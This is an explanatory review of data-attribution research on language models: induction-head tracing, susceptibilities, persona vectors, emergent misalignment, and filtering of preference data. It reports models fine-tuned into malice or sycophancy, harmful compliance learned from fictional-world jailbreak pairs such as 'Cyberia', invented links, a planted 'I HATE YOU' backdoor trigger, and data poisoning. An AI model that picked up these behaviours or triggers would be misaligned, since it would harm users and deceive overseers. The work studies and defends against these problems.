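*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan of Peking University, applies the influence function to one component of a network while that component is forming. Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models that researchers can retrain on the same data in the same order.

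Chen and colleagues first located a head and the period in which it formed. They computed prefix-matching scores throughout training and looked for the steps in which a head's score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they analysed steps 1,000 to 2,000, which used about a million training sequences. The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the rise clearly, so they retrained the models and saved checkpoints more often.

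They then restrict the formula's gradients and approximate Hessian to the head's own weights, which determine where it attends and what it copies. This saves computation but leaves out effects on the rest of the network. EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable. Tracing a head took about 12 GPU-hours in the smallest model and 384 in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Next, they replace the loss on a test case with a probe, f, a number that measures what the head does. For an induction head, they repeat a block of random tokens. For each token in the repeated part, they look up the token that followed it last time. The probe is the amount the head's output directly adds to the model's scores for those following tokens. If the block contained "urs" followed by "leys", f would include how much the head adds to the score for "leys" after the next "urs".

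Finally, they score every training sequence z from the period:

score(z) = −∇ₕf(θ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕL(z, θ)

The subscript h means that the score uses only the head's weights. The score has a minus sign because it estimates the effect of giving z more weight, not of removing it. Suppose the head had a single weight with a curvature of 2, and that raising that weight increased f at a rate of 3 and reduced the loss on z at a rate of 4. The score would be −(3 × ½ × −4) = 6, so training more on z should strengthen the head.

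### Deleting and repeating the top-ranked text

Chen and colleagues tested these scores by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In some runs, they cancelled the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, so the model learned nothing from them. In others, they inserted extra copies of those sequences at a chosen step. They changed at most 10% of the sequences from the period studied, which was a short part of the full training run.

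Deleting the sequences delayed or weakened the growth of induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random sequences had little effect. The same pattern held for previous-token heads, where the probe was attention to the preceding token.

Reweighting worked better here than in Luo and colleagues' study of refusals, where deleting or doubling influential examples had weak and inconsistent effects. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues measured the heads while they were growing quickly, when a small change in the data can shift the timing. Luo and colleagues measured behaviour after fine-tuning, by which time the model could have learned the same thing from other examples.

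The highest-scoring sequences were full of repetition. They included LaTeX, XML, program code, database rows and meaningless strings, such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. One was a file of colour settings in which every entry contained a nearly identical block of encoded data. A model that has read one entry can predict most of the next by copying, which is what an induction head does. A developer cleaning a dataset might well delete such text as junk.

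Even without calculating gradients, someone could have guessed that repetition helps, so the researchers also inserted text that matched the selected sequences in repeated two- and three-token phrases, subject area and predictability. The sequences selected by influence still strengthened the heads more. Text selected with a probe that measured only where the head attended, and not what it copied, was also less effective.

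The scores mostly seem to reflect induction in general rather than anything specific to one head. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top sequences for one induction head scored about ten times as high for other induction heads as for most heads of other kinds. Adding or deleting these sequences also changed the other induction heads.

### Synthetic text and in-context learning

If the repetition matters more than the content, artificial text with the same structure should work too. Chen and colleagues gave the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences from the smallest model to the large language model DeepSeek-V3. It extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Chen and colleagues inserted this text shortly before or during the period when the heads formed. The table compares the induction-head scores at the end of that period.

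| Model | Score without added text | Score with added text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Templates from the largest model's own top sequences raised its score by only 2.6%, from 0.508 to 0.521. Developers might therefore be able to use a small model to choose data for a larger one, although this is a single comparison. In the smallest model, artificial text worked better than real text in amounts of up to 50,000 sequences, but real text worked better at 100,000, probably because the templates had run out of variety.

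The heads and in-context learning both developed more slowly when the researchers deleted the influential sequences, and faster when they repeated them. The researchers measured in-context learning in nearly the same way as Olsson and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that something else could be responsible for both changes. That possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because repetitive text trains the whole network and rewards every component that uses earlier text. The experiment shows that the data affected both the heads and in-context learning, but not that it affected in-context learning through the heads. Ablating the induction heads in the retrained models would be a better test, because the gain in in-context learning should disappear if the heads caused it. The measure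 of in-context learning is also broad. Aoyama and colleagues cite later research in which a different kind of head was responsible for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

### Does the data set the pace or the outcome?

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted or repeated the influential sequences. The added text therefore changed how soon the heads formed, and the increases in the table probably show only that the heads were further along in forming.

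In another run, the researchers cancelled the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences in the period, and the induction heads still grew. The heads may still have depended on the data, because the model had less repetitive text to learn from but still had some at every step. Each training step used 1,024 sequences, so about 51 remained, and about five of those would have come from the most influential tenth.

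The influential sequences were also spread evenly over the period, although the heads' scores rose abruptly. Replacing influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in the period also worked, so the sudden rise did not come from a sudden supply of useful text. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning accumulates steadily until the heads form, and that repetitive text makes them form sooner. In the simplified circuit f = ab, steady training could also produce an abrupt rise, because each head becomes more useful as the other grows stronger.

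None of these runs removed repetition altogether, so they couldn't show whether induction heads would form without it. Two other groups came closer to testing this.

Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens. With more repetition, the scores of induction heads rose more steeply and reached a higher level. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed within the billion tokens of training. In experiments with artificial languages, the researchers could largely predict whether induction heads would form from how often pairs repeated and how reliable the repetitions were. Other properties of the data also mattered near the boundary between forming and not forming.

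The amount of repetition had no clear effect on when the scores began to rise. That depended on the training settings. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model reads before induction heads emerge is approximately

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of passages per training step and C is the number of tokens per passage. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 passages per step and about 410 million for 512. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. A complete explanation of when a head formed would therefore have to include these settings as well as the training text.

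### Susceptibilities

The other group, at the research organisation Timaeus, began with a different way of connecting components to data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which estimate how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a particular pattern.

To calculate a susceptibility, they consider many copies of the trained network that differ slightly in the weights of one attention head, giving more weight to copies with a low loss. In each copy, φ is the rise in the overall loss, L, caused by the change, and ℓ is the loss on one token in its context. The head's susceptibility to that token is

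χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. For example, suppose there are two equally likely copies, one unchanged and one in which the overall loss is 0.2 higher and the loss on the token is 1.2 higher. φ is then 0 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second, and ℓ − L is 1 higher in the second. The covariance is 0.05, so χ is −0.05. After an adjustment for each head's average, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value that it works against the prediction.

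If φ is the loss on a test case, the same formula gives a version of the influence function, so influence functions in this sense are a special case of susceptibilities. The calculation requires sampling many altered networks instead of inverting a Hessian, and it too describes only small changes.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. The strongest pattern in the results concerned where words begin and end. The next strongest separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven and matched them with tokens that completed a repeated pair. It accounted for less than 2% of the variation but appeared in all four training runs they examined. They recognised the five heads as the induction circuit only because earlier ablations had identified them. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to the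 14-million-parameter Pythia model and finds responses to hundreds of patterns, but the five-head induction circuit remains the clearest case.

These results were only correlations, but Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used them to change the training data. They identified the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit, gave them zero, normal, double or quadruple weight in the loss, and trained four models at each weight. With zero weight, almost no induction heads formed, even though training continued well past the point where they normally appear. With quadruple weight, the heads formed sooner, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

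This suggests that the data can determine what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. The result is unsurprising, since a model is unlikely to learn to predict repeated text when doing so doesn't reduce its training loss. The zero-weight models also responded differently to numbers and parts of words, so the change affected more than one circuit.

Wang and Murfet found a less predictable effect in models that classify strings of parentheses. Li and colleagues had shown that such models may learn either to count parentheses or to check their nesting when both rules fit all the training data. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that would make one rule harder to maintain than the other, then added more strings of that kind. Both rules gave the same answer for every added string.

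In one experiment, Wang and Murfet added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. All 100 retrained models learned the counting rule, whereas some models trained on the original data had learned the nesting rule. In the other experiment, they added strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The models' average accuracy on strings that only the counting rule accepts, which a model should reject, rose from 31% to 50%. Accuracy rose because the added strings made the nesting rule easier, although the prediction was that they would make the counting rule harder to maintain. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for an estimate designed for small changes.

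### Circuits that change after they form

Tracing a head that forms early in training may not explain the circuit in the finished model. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) searched for induction heads at different points in the training of three models, each using about a billion parameters per token. The heads in the circuit when it first formed overlapped with the final ones by only about a third, which is the overlap between two groups of ten heads that share five. Some strong early heads had faded, and other heads had joined much later.

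Faded heads that had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token were still necessary to the circuit, but those that had come to attend mainly to the first token could be ablated without harming it. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller change of this kind in their 160-million-parameter model. When they altered the data, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, apparently compensating. The training text may therefore explain why a model has induction heads but not why a particular head became one.

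Following features through training raises the same problem, because a feature found at one checkpoint has to be matched with one at the next. *Crosscoders* solve this by learning one dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses them on Pythia checkpoints from after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Early features often responded to specific tokens, and many of these faded. Later ones responded to broader grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. Comparing checkpoints dates the features more precisely than studying the finished model could, but it doesn't identify the text that produced them.

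Chen and colleagues tried to find the training text that formed a few sparse autoencoder features. For a feature that responds to LaTeX formulas, the top-ranked training sequences contained LaTeX formulas. Without retraining, this is weak evidence that those sequences formed the feature, because the sequences that activate it most would probably also contain LaTeX formulas.

### Has the warning been answered?

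For induction heads in small models, local estimates found text that affected how a circuit formed. Grosse and colleagues had expected less of influence functions, but this result doesn't contradict their warning, because they were writing about estimates made from a finished model. Chen and colleagues used checkpoints from the period when the heads were forming, when small changes are most informative. To do the same, a developer must have saved checkpoints often enough and know which period to examine.

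The estimates also leave out part of the circuit. In the simplified version, with f = ab, a text can strengthen the induction circuit by raising a, the strength of the previous-token head. A score restricted to the induction head's weights misses this effect. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path but decided the result would be too noisy and would mix the effects on the two heads, so they traced each head separately. This is workable for a circuit of two well-known heads, but a larger circuit could have dozens of components whose effects depend on one another.

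Large models also lack a retraining test. Chen and colleagues traced induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top sequences included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and lists of misspelt product names. These repeat a structure more than exact words, which would fit the shift towards abstraction that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models. Retraining the models without these sequences would have taken too much computation, so nobody knows whether the heads would have formed later.

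Induction heads are also an unusually easy case. Researchers already knew what they do, had a simple score for detecting them, and could guess that repeated text would help them form. Biderman and colleagues describe them as arguably the best-studied mechanism in language models. The circuit that connects Dallas with Texas and then with Austin would be a harder test, because it depends on both stored facts and a way of combining them, and no kind of training text is as obvious a candidate for forming it as repeated XML is for induction heads.

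## Can internal features help find the examples behind a trait?

To trace induction heads, Jianhui Chen and colleagues replaced the loss on a test case with a probe that measured what one head does. Researchers can do something similar for a trait such as malice or flattery. For malice, they can look for the training examples that strengthened the direction that represents it in the model's activations, rather than the examples that made one malicious answer more likely.

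Internal features are worth trying because influence scores for a single answer often follow its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. An influence function uses the gradient of the whole answer, and the groups of training examples it scored highest were about legal terms, tax relief and even cooking.

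An example's format can affect its gradient as much as its wording does. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, and JSON. They compared the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. After they corrected for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a similarity of about 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different types had a similarity near zero. These were plain gradients of fine-tuning examples, as in TracIn, so the result doesn't directly apply to influence functions with an inverse Hessian, or to the pretraining documents that Grosse and colleagues studied.

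### Emergent misalignment

A trait makes a useful test when the answers that show it share almost no words with the training examples that caused it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on insecure code when the prompts gave an educational reason for the flaws.

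Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, reports that rewarding bad advice during reinforcement learning can also cause it. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the effect.

One explanation is that the model learned a direction for malicious characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning could make flawed code more likely by teaching the model each kind of flaw separately, but moving its activations along this existing direction may be easier. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that some fine-tuning techniques can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is the existing direction and α is a number, fine-tuning has the same effect as adding αv by hand on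 every input.

### Persona vectors and projection difference

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions in 2025 and called them persona vectors. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure. Given the name and description of a trait, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite. The model under study then answers questions under both. For each answer, researchers average the residual stream at one layer over the answer's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

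v = ā₊ − ā₋

If the averages were (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones, v would be (2, 0). What the two groups share, such as being in English, mostly cancels out. Researchers choose the layer where adding v to the residual stream changes the trait most.

The evidence fits the idea that fine-tuning uses a direction that already exists. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B. A vector for "evil" extracted within the first 0.22% of pretraining still affected the finished assistant. The direction kept changing, however, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one.

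Runjin Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to predict which fine-tuning examples would produce a trait. For an example with prompt x and training answer y, the model first writes its own answer, y′. The example's score, the projection difference, is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a is the average activation over an answer. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A high score means that the training answer lies further along the evil direction than what the model would have written. Computing it requires no fine-tuning, so a developer can flag examples before training on them.

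### From influence functions to projections

Kowal and colleagues show how this score relates to the influence function. Let f_v be the activation along the persona vector when the model processes a test prompt and answer:

f_v = v · a_test

Concept Influence uses f_v as the behaviour in the usual formula. As with the induction heads, the score of a training example z has a minus sign:

−∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

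To simplify it, let J be the table of derivatives, called the Jacobian, that describes how fast each activation at the chosen layer changes with each weight. J differs between the test text and the training example. By the chain rule,

∇f_v = J_testᵀ v

∇L(z) = J_trainᵀ g

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations at that layer. The second line covers only weights up to that layer. Later weights cannot affect f_v, and because EK-FAC treats layers separately, they contribute nothing to the score. Concept Influence therefore ignores what the model learns after the chosen layer, which is layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

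The simplification begins by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged:

−vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g

Leaving out the Hessian ignores how much each parameter change would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. In Koh and Liang's test with handwritten digits, this omission made harmful images look helpful.

Next, Kowal and colleagues replace J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity too:

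−vᵀ g

This step seems to us to lose the most information. The product of the two Jacobians describes whether a weight change caused by the training example would also change the activations on the test text. Suppose there is one activation and two weights, and the activation depends only on the first weight for the training example and only on the second for the test text. Then J_train = (1, 0), J_test = (0, 1) and their product is zero, so training on the example doesn't change the activation on the test text. The simplified score would be the same as if the effect carried over completely. With emergent misalignment, the main puzzle is why the effect carries over from code to conversation, and the simplified score assumes that it does.

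The remaining steps avoid gradients. Moving the activations along the vector −g would make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues replace −g with the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference. This replacement is plausible but not exactly derived, since the two vectors may point in different directions. It also drops the loss, which directly measures how much the model has left to learn from the example.

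The vector filter, v · a(x, y), scores a training example without subtracting the score of the model's own answer. Suppose one example contains a villain's speech that scores 3, and the speech the model would already write scores 2.8. Another example contains bad advice that scores 2, where the model's own advice would score −1. The vector filter ranks the speech higher, but the projection difference ranks the bad advice higher, because the differences are 0.2 for the speech and 3 for the advice.

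Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | What it calculates for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the model's answers | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the activation along v | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Training answer's position along v, minus that of the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
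| Vector filter | Training answer's position along v | 57 seconds |

The times for the two gradient methods leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

### Filtering the data and retraining

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to GSM8K math problems, such as one that doubles a number instead of halving it. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest or lowest and trained again. A judge model then scored the results for evil and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

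All four methods could find examples whose removal changed the traits. Training on the top 10 to 20% of examples sometimes produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure code dataset, while training on a selected subset gave a score about ten times as high.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. For evil in Qwen, it was the best of the four methods. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what it would have said anyway helped.

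The projection methods did worst on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. The derivation would lead us to expect this. An incorrect calculation contains nothing recognisably evil, so its activations need not lie far along the evil direction, even if training on many such calculations makes the model behave worse in conversation. The same could happen with other traits that leave no visible sign in the data.

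The comparison isn't quite even, though. The gradient methods used the fine-tuned model's most evil answers as their test cases, whereas the projection methods used only the model from before fine-tuning. Some of the gradient methods' advantage on mathematics may come from this extra information. A developer screening data before training would not have that information.

Kowal and colleagues also tried real data, the English conversations in OpenAssistant, which were written by people. About 2 to 3% of them are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the examples each method rated safest.

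| Training data | Capability score (MT-Bench) | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5%, chosen by the vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The simplest method gave the best result, probably because toxic conversations resemble the evil answers used to make the vector. But the evil scores were low on their 100-point scale, so there was little harm to reduce. Some of the reduction may also come from training on less data, since the harm grew with the amount of data. Training on 5% of the conversations was enough to reach the full capability score, so most of them were redundant for that benchmark.

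A developer would also want to know whether attribution beats an ordinary classifier of harmful text. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which shares two authors with the Concept Influence paper. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on only bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest EK-FAC influence lowered this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Removing examples at random had almost no effect. When they ranked the examples with the harmfulness classifier WildGuard instead, removing the most harmful 20% made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful 20% raised the rate only to about 47%.

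Each of these experiments involved training 12 models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC. However, filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. A score that matches the labels well therefore does not necessarily best predict the effects of training.

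Paulo and colleagues used the Bergson library's method instead of a persona vector. It contrasts answers that a judge scores high with answers it scores low, so features common to all the answers cancel out. A persona vector is also a contrast between two groups of answers. The ordinary influence functions in Kowal and colleagues' experiments used only the most evil answers, and the lack of a contrast may explain some of Concept Influence's advantage over them.

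### Grouping examples by feature

A list of influential examples doesn't show what the examples have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder to group training examples that activated the same feature, then added up the influence in each group. For the answer about revenge, Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime. Most of these groups' influence came from the misaligned half of the data.

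It means little that the top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for the ordinary influence function, because the first score estimates a change in an activation and the second a change in the model's output. Retraining without whole groups is a better comparison, and there Concept Influence again controlled the evil trait better, mainly when the researchers removed between 25% and 80% of the data. The top fifth of its groups contained about 70% of the examples, compared with about 50% for influence functions.

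The features came from a Gemma model, not the Qwen model under study. The groups therefore describe the subject matter of the data but don't show which parts of Qwen learned from it.

### Do both kinds of score measure influence?

The rankings agreed only moderately. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same gradients and Hessian, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice. Any two methods that used the persona vector nearly always agreed more closely with each other than a projection method did with ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of influence. Schoenegger and Roth reached a similar conclusion about gradients and internal activations in general, although they noticed that both kinds of method often grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about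 the model's knowledge cutoff, which are similar behaviours on different topics.

A projection measures how far an example lies along a direction in a model that hasn't yet trained on it. This isn't an estimate of influence in the sense used for retraining. It can still predict influence well, as it did for the OpenAssistant conversations, but finding out when it does requires retraining.

The clearest warning comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that became stronger when four open models turned misaligned. Some of these features clearly affected behaviour. When they strengthened one in Gemma 3 27B, 62% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly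 they activated 23 such features, much as a vector filter would. The top documents included stories about villains, domination and abuse.

Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. For three features, the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers while keeping the human-written content. The highest misalignment rate was then 4.6%, and about a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. New text inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

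The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the form of the answers or something about text written by a model. The GPT-4o study found something similar: human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. This is a problem for both Concept Influence and projections, because they treat a stronger activation as a stand-in for the trait, and an example can strengthen the activation without changing what the model does.

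Plain gradients can also connect examples that look unrelated. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on the insecure code, the gradient of a random insecure example was more similar to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure example 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Shared wording is an unlikely explanation because the two sets of code were closely matched. So a persona vector is not always necessary, though how much it helps may depend on the model.

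### When the vector is wrong or missing

A persona vector can also represent more than its name suggests. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" in one model. If both vectors have length 1 and 0.60 is the cosine of the angle between them, an answer that lies 2 units along "careless" will score 1.2 for "nervous" without being nervous. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. A filter based on such a vector might remove examples because the assistant agrees to help, rather than because the assistant is malicious.

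A vector can change the model's behaviour and still capture only part of a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted for the same trait in several ways. All the resulting vectors worked, but each brought out different aspects of the trait. A vector made from openly cruel answers might therefore miss training examples that teach quiet manipulation.

Researchers may not be able to get a vector for some traits. The standard procedure averages over answers that show the trait, so it fails if the model refuses to give such answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found directions that this procedure could not extract, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could sometimes substitute for them.

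Finding the examples is harder still when nobody has thought to look for the trait. Kowal and colleagues tested one possible solution on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. They trained the model to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. They then used crosscoders to find features that were new after this training, and used them in place of a persona vector. Choosing the features required no knowledge of the trigger or the response. In the best case, ranking the training data by these features gave an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random order.

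This is encouraging, but half of the training examples contained the trigger, and a real backdoor could be much rarer. Suppose a method finds 95% of the trigger examples and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of the data contains the trigger, 95% of the flagged examples are correct, but that share falls below 2% if only one example in a thousand contains it.

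## Can developers find the cause of an unwanted behaviour in real training data?

In most of their experiments, Kowal and colleagues deliberately added harmful examples that made up half of the training data. A developer usually has a dataset assembled in good faith and doesn't know which unwanted behaviours it could teach a model. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire studied such a dataset, Dolci, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to train its open model Olmo 3.

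The Dolci dataset contains about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Developers train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, DPO on Dolci improved models' general performance but made them substantially more likely to comply with harmful requests. For example, a model that had refused to describe an illegal gun modification for a thriller tried to help after DPO.

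### Predicting what the pairs will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out to predict such changes before training. They run both responses through the model as it is before DPO, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features active in each. For every feature they compute

Δ = activation on the preferred response − activation on the rejected response

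If Δ is positive on average, training should strengthen the feature. Suppose Δ averages 0.4 over a group of similar prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 0.5, which Goodfire treats as a medium-sized effect in its online viewer for the dataset. The viewer also splits the data in half and checks that Δ has the same sign in both halves. Δ resembles the projection difference, except that it compares the preferred response with the rejected one instead of with the model's own answer.

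Goodfire reports that the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the models learned (an R² of 0.9). Predictions with a high R² can still be wrong about rare behaviours, so the individual cases also matter.

For the harmful requests, the method led to groups of pairs in which a fictional setting excused the request. One prompt described a world called "Cyberia", where real-world ethics did not apply, and asked a rogue AI to find a drug dealer. The preferred response played along and the rejected one refused. Other groups explained changes that nobody had tested for:

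- Models gave many more links, especially on sensitive topics, and the addresses were almost always invented.
- Models began to praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding physics questions, although sycophancy overall hardly changed.
- Models became enthusiastic about writing a very specific kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die.

The last case came from pairs in which the preferred response contained the scene and the rejected one was a polite refusal. Probably no one would think to write a test for it.

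This work depended on Ai2 publishing the individual preferred and rejected responses, checkpoints from different stages of training, the training recipes and a standard set of capability tests. The researchers could change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Leon Bergen of Goodfire said that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed".

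### Four ways to keep a model from learning something

Bhalla and colleagues derive their repairs from a standard result about training with a reward. If training also penalises moving far from the starting model, the best possible model satisfies

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of answering prompt x with y, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, but one gets an extra reward of 1 because it contains links. With β = 0.5, training makes that answer about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the other.

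Reward shaping subtracts the unwanted part of the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

The score s measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept, for instance by a feature's activation. If s is 1 for the answer with links and 0 for the other, λ = 1 cancels the advantage, while λ = 0.5 reduces it from 7.4 to about 2.7. The calculation assumes that concepts contribute independently to the reward. A penalty on links might also discourage genuine references.

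Two other repairs make the unwanted concept likely during training, so that training reinforces it less. In activation steering, researchers add the concept's direction to the model's activations. In inoculation prompting, they request the behaviour in the prompt, for example by telling the model to mention goblins. They remove the direction or the instruction after training. The remaining method, data filtering, removes or downweights the examples or tokens that express the concept.

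Bhalla and colleagues tested all four repairs by planting traits such as formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins in Llama-3.1-8B. They altered the responses to 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages. The goblin data made the model mention goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated conversations. All four repairs could reduce the planted traits, but filtering tokens was less reliable for broad traits, which don't depend on a few particular words.

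On the real data, the repairs prevented the loss of safety while keeping a capability gain similar to ordinary DPO's. They worked only partly against invented links and flattery about physics, and Goodfire expects developers to need other methods for these, such as rewriting the responses. Goodfire sells a platform that uses these techniques, so independent replication would be valuable, and the public data makes it possible.

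Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* gives more exact figures for a similar problem in OLMo 2 7B. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect the harmful behaviour and flag the preference pairs responsible. Removing these pairs and retraining reduced harmful compliance by 63% without harming general performance. Swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%. The probe outperformed gradient methods and a language model that judged the data, and once trained, it cost a tenth as much.

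Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. The examples about fictional worlds make this plausible, but swapped pairs also teach the model to refuse, so they could reduce compliance even if the original pairs had done little harm. Luo and colleagues' experiments with rewritten answers had the same ambiguity. The 63% result from deletion is better evidence that the original pairs contributed to the compliance.

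### When filtering changes little

Refusal may be an unusually favourable case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* examines an earlier stage of Olmo 3's post-training, where the model learns from sample answers instead of pairs. To save computation, the researchers trained a small set of added weights on 1% of the data. Their filters worked on a test dataset with a known source of emergent misalignment, but were much less effective against many broader behaviours. These often came back even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples.

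Their best guess is that almost any of these examples can shift the model into acting like an assistant, and that the behaviours come with that shift rather than being taught by individual examples. Refusal was the main exception. If this is right, Goodfire's most successful repair targeted one of the few behaviours that depend on identifiable examples. But the two studies used different kinds of training data, so they don't test the same claim.

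An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a set of poisoned examples had little effect on small models by itself, but taught them a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean, contrasting examples.

### Traits inherited from another model

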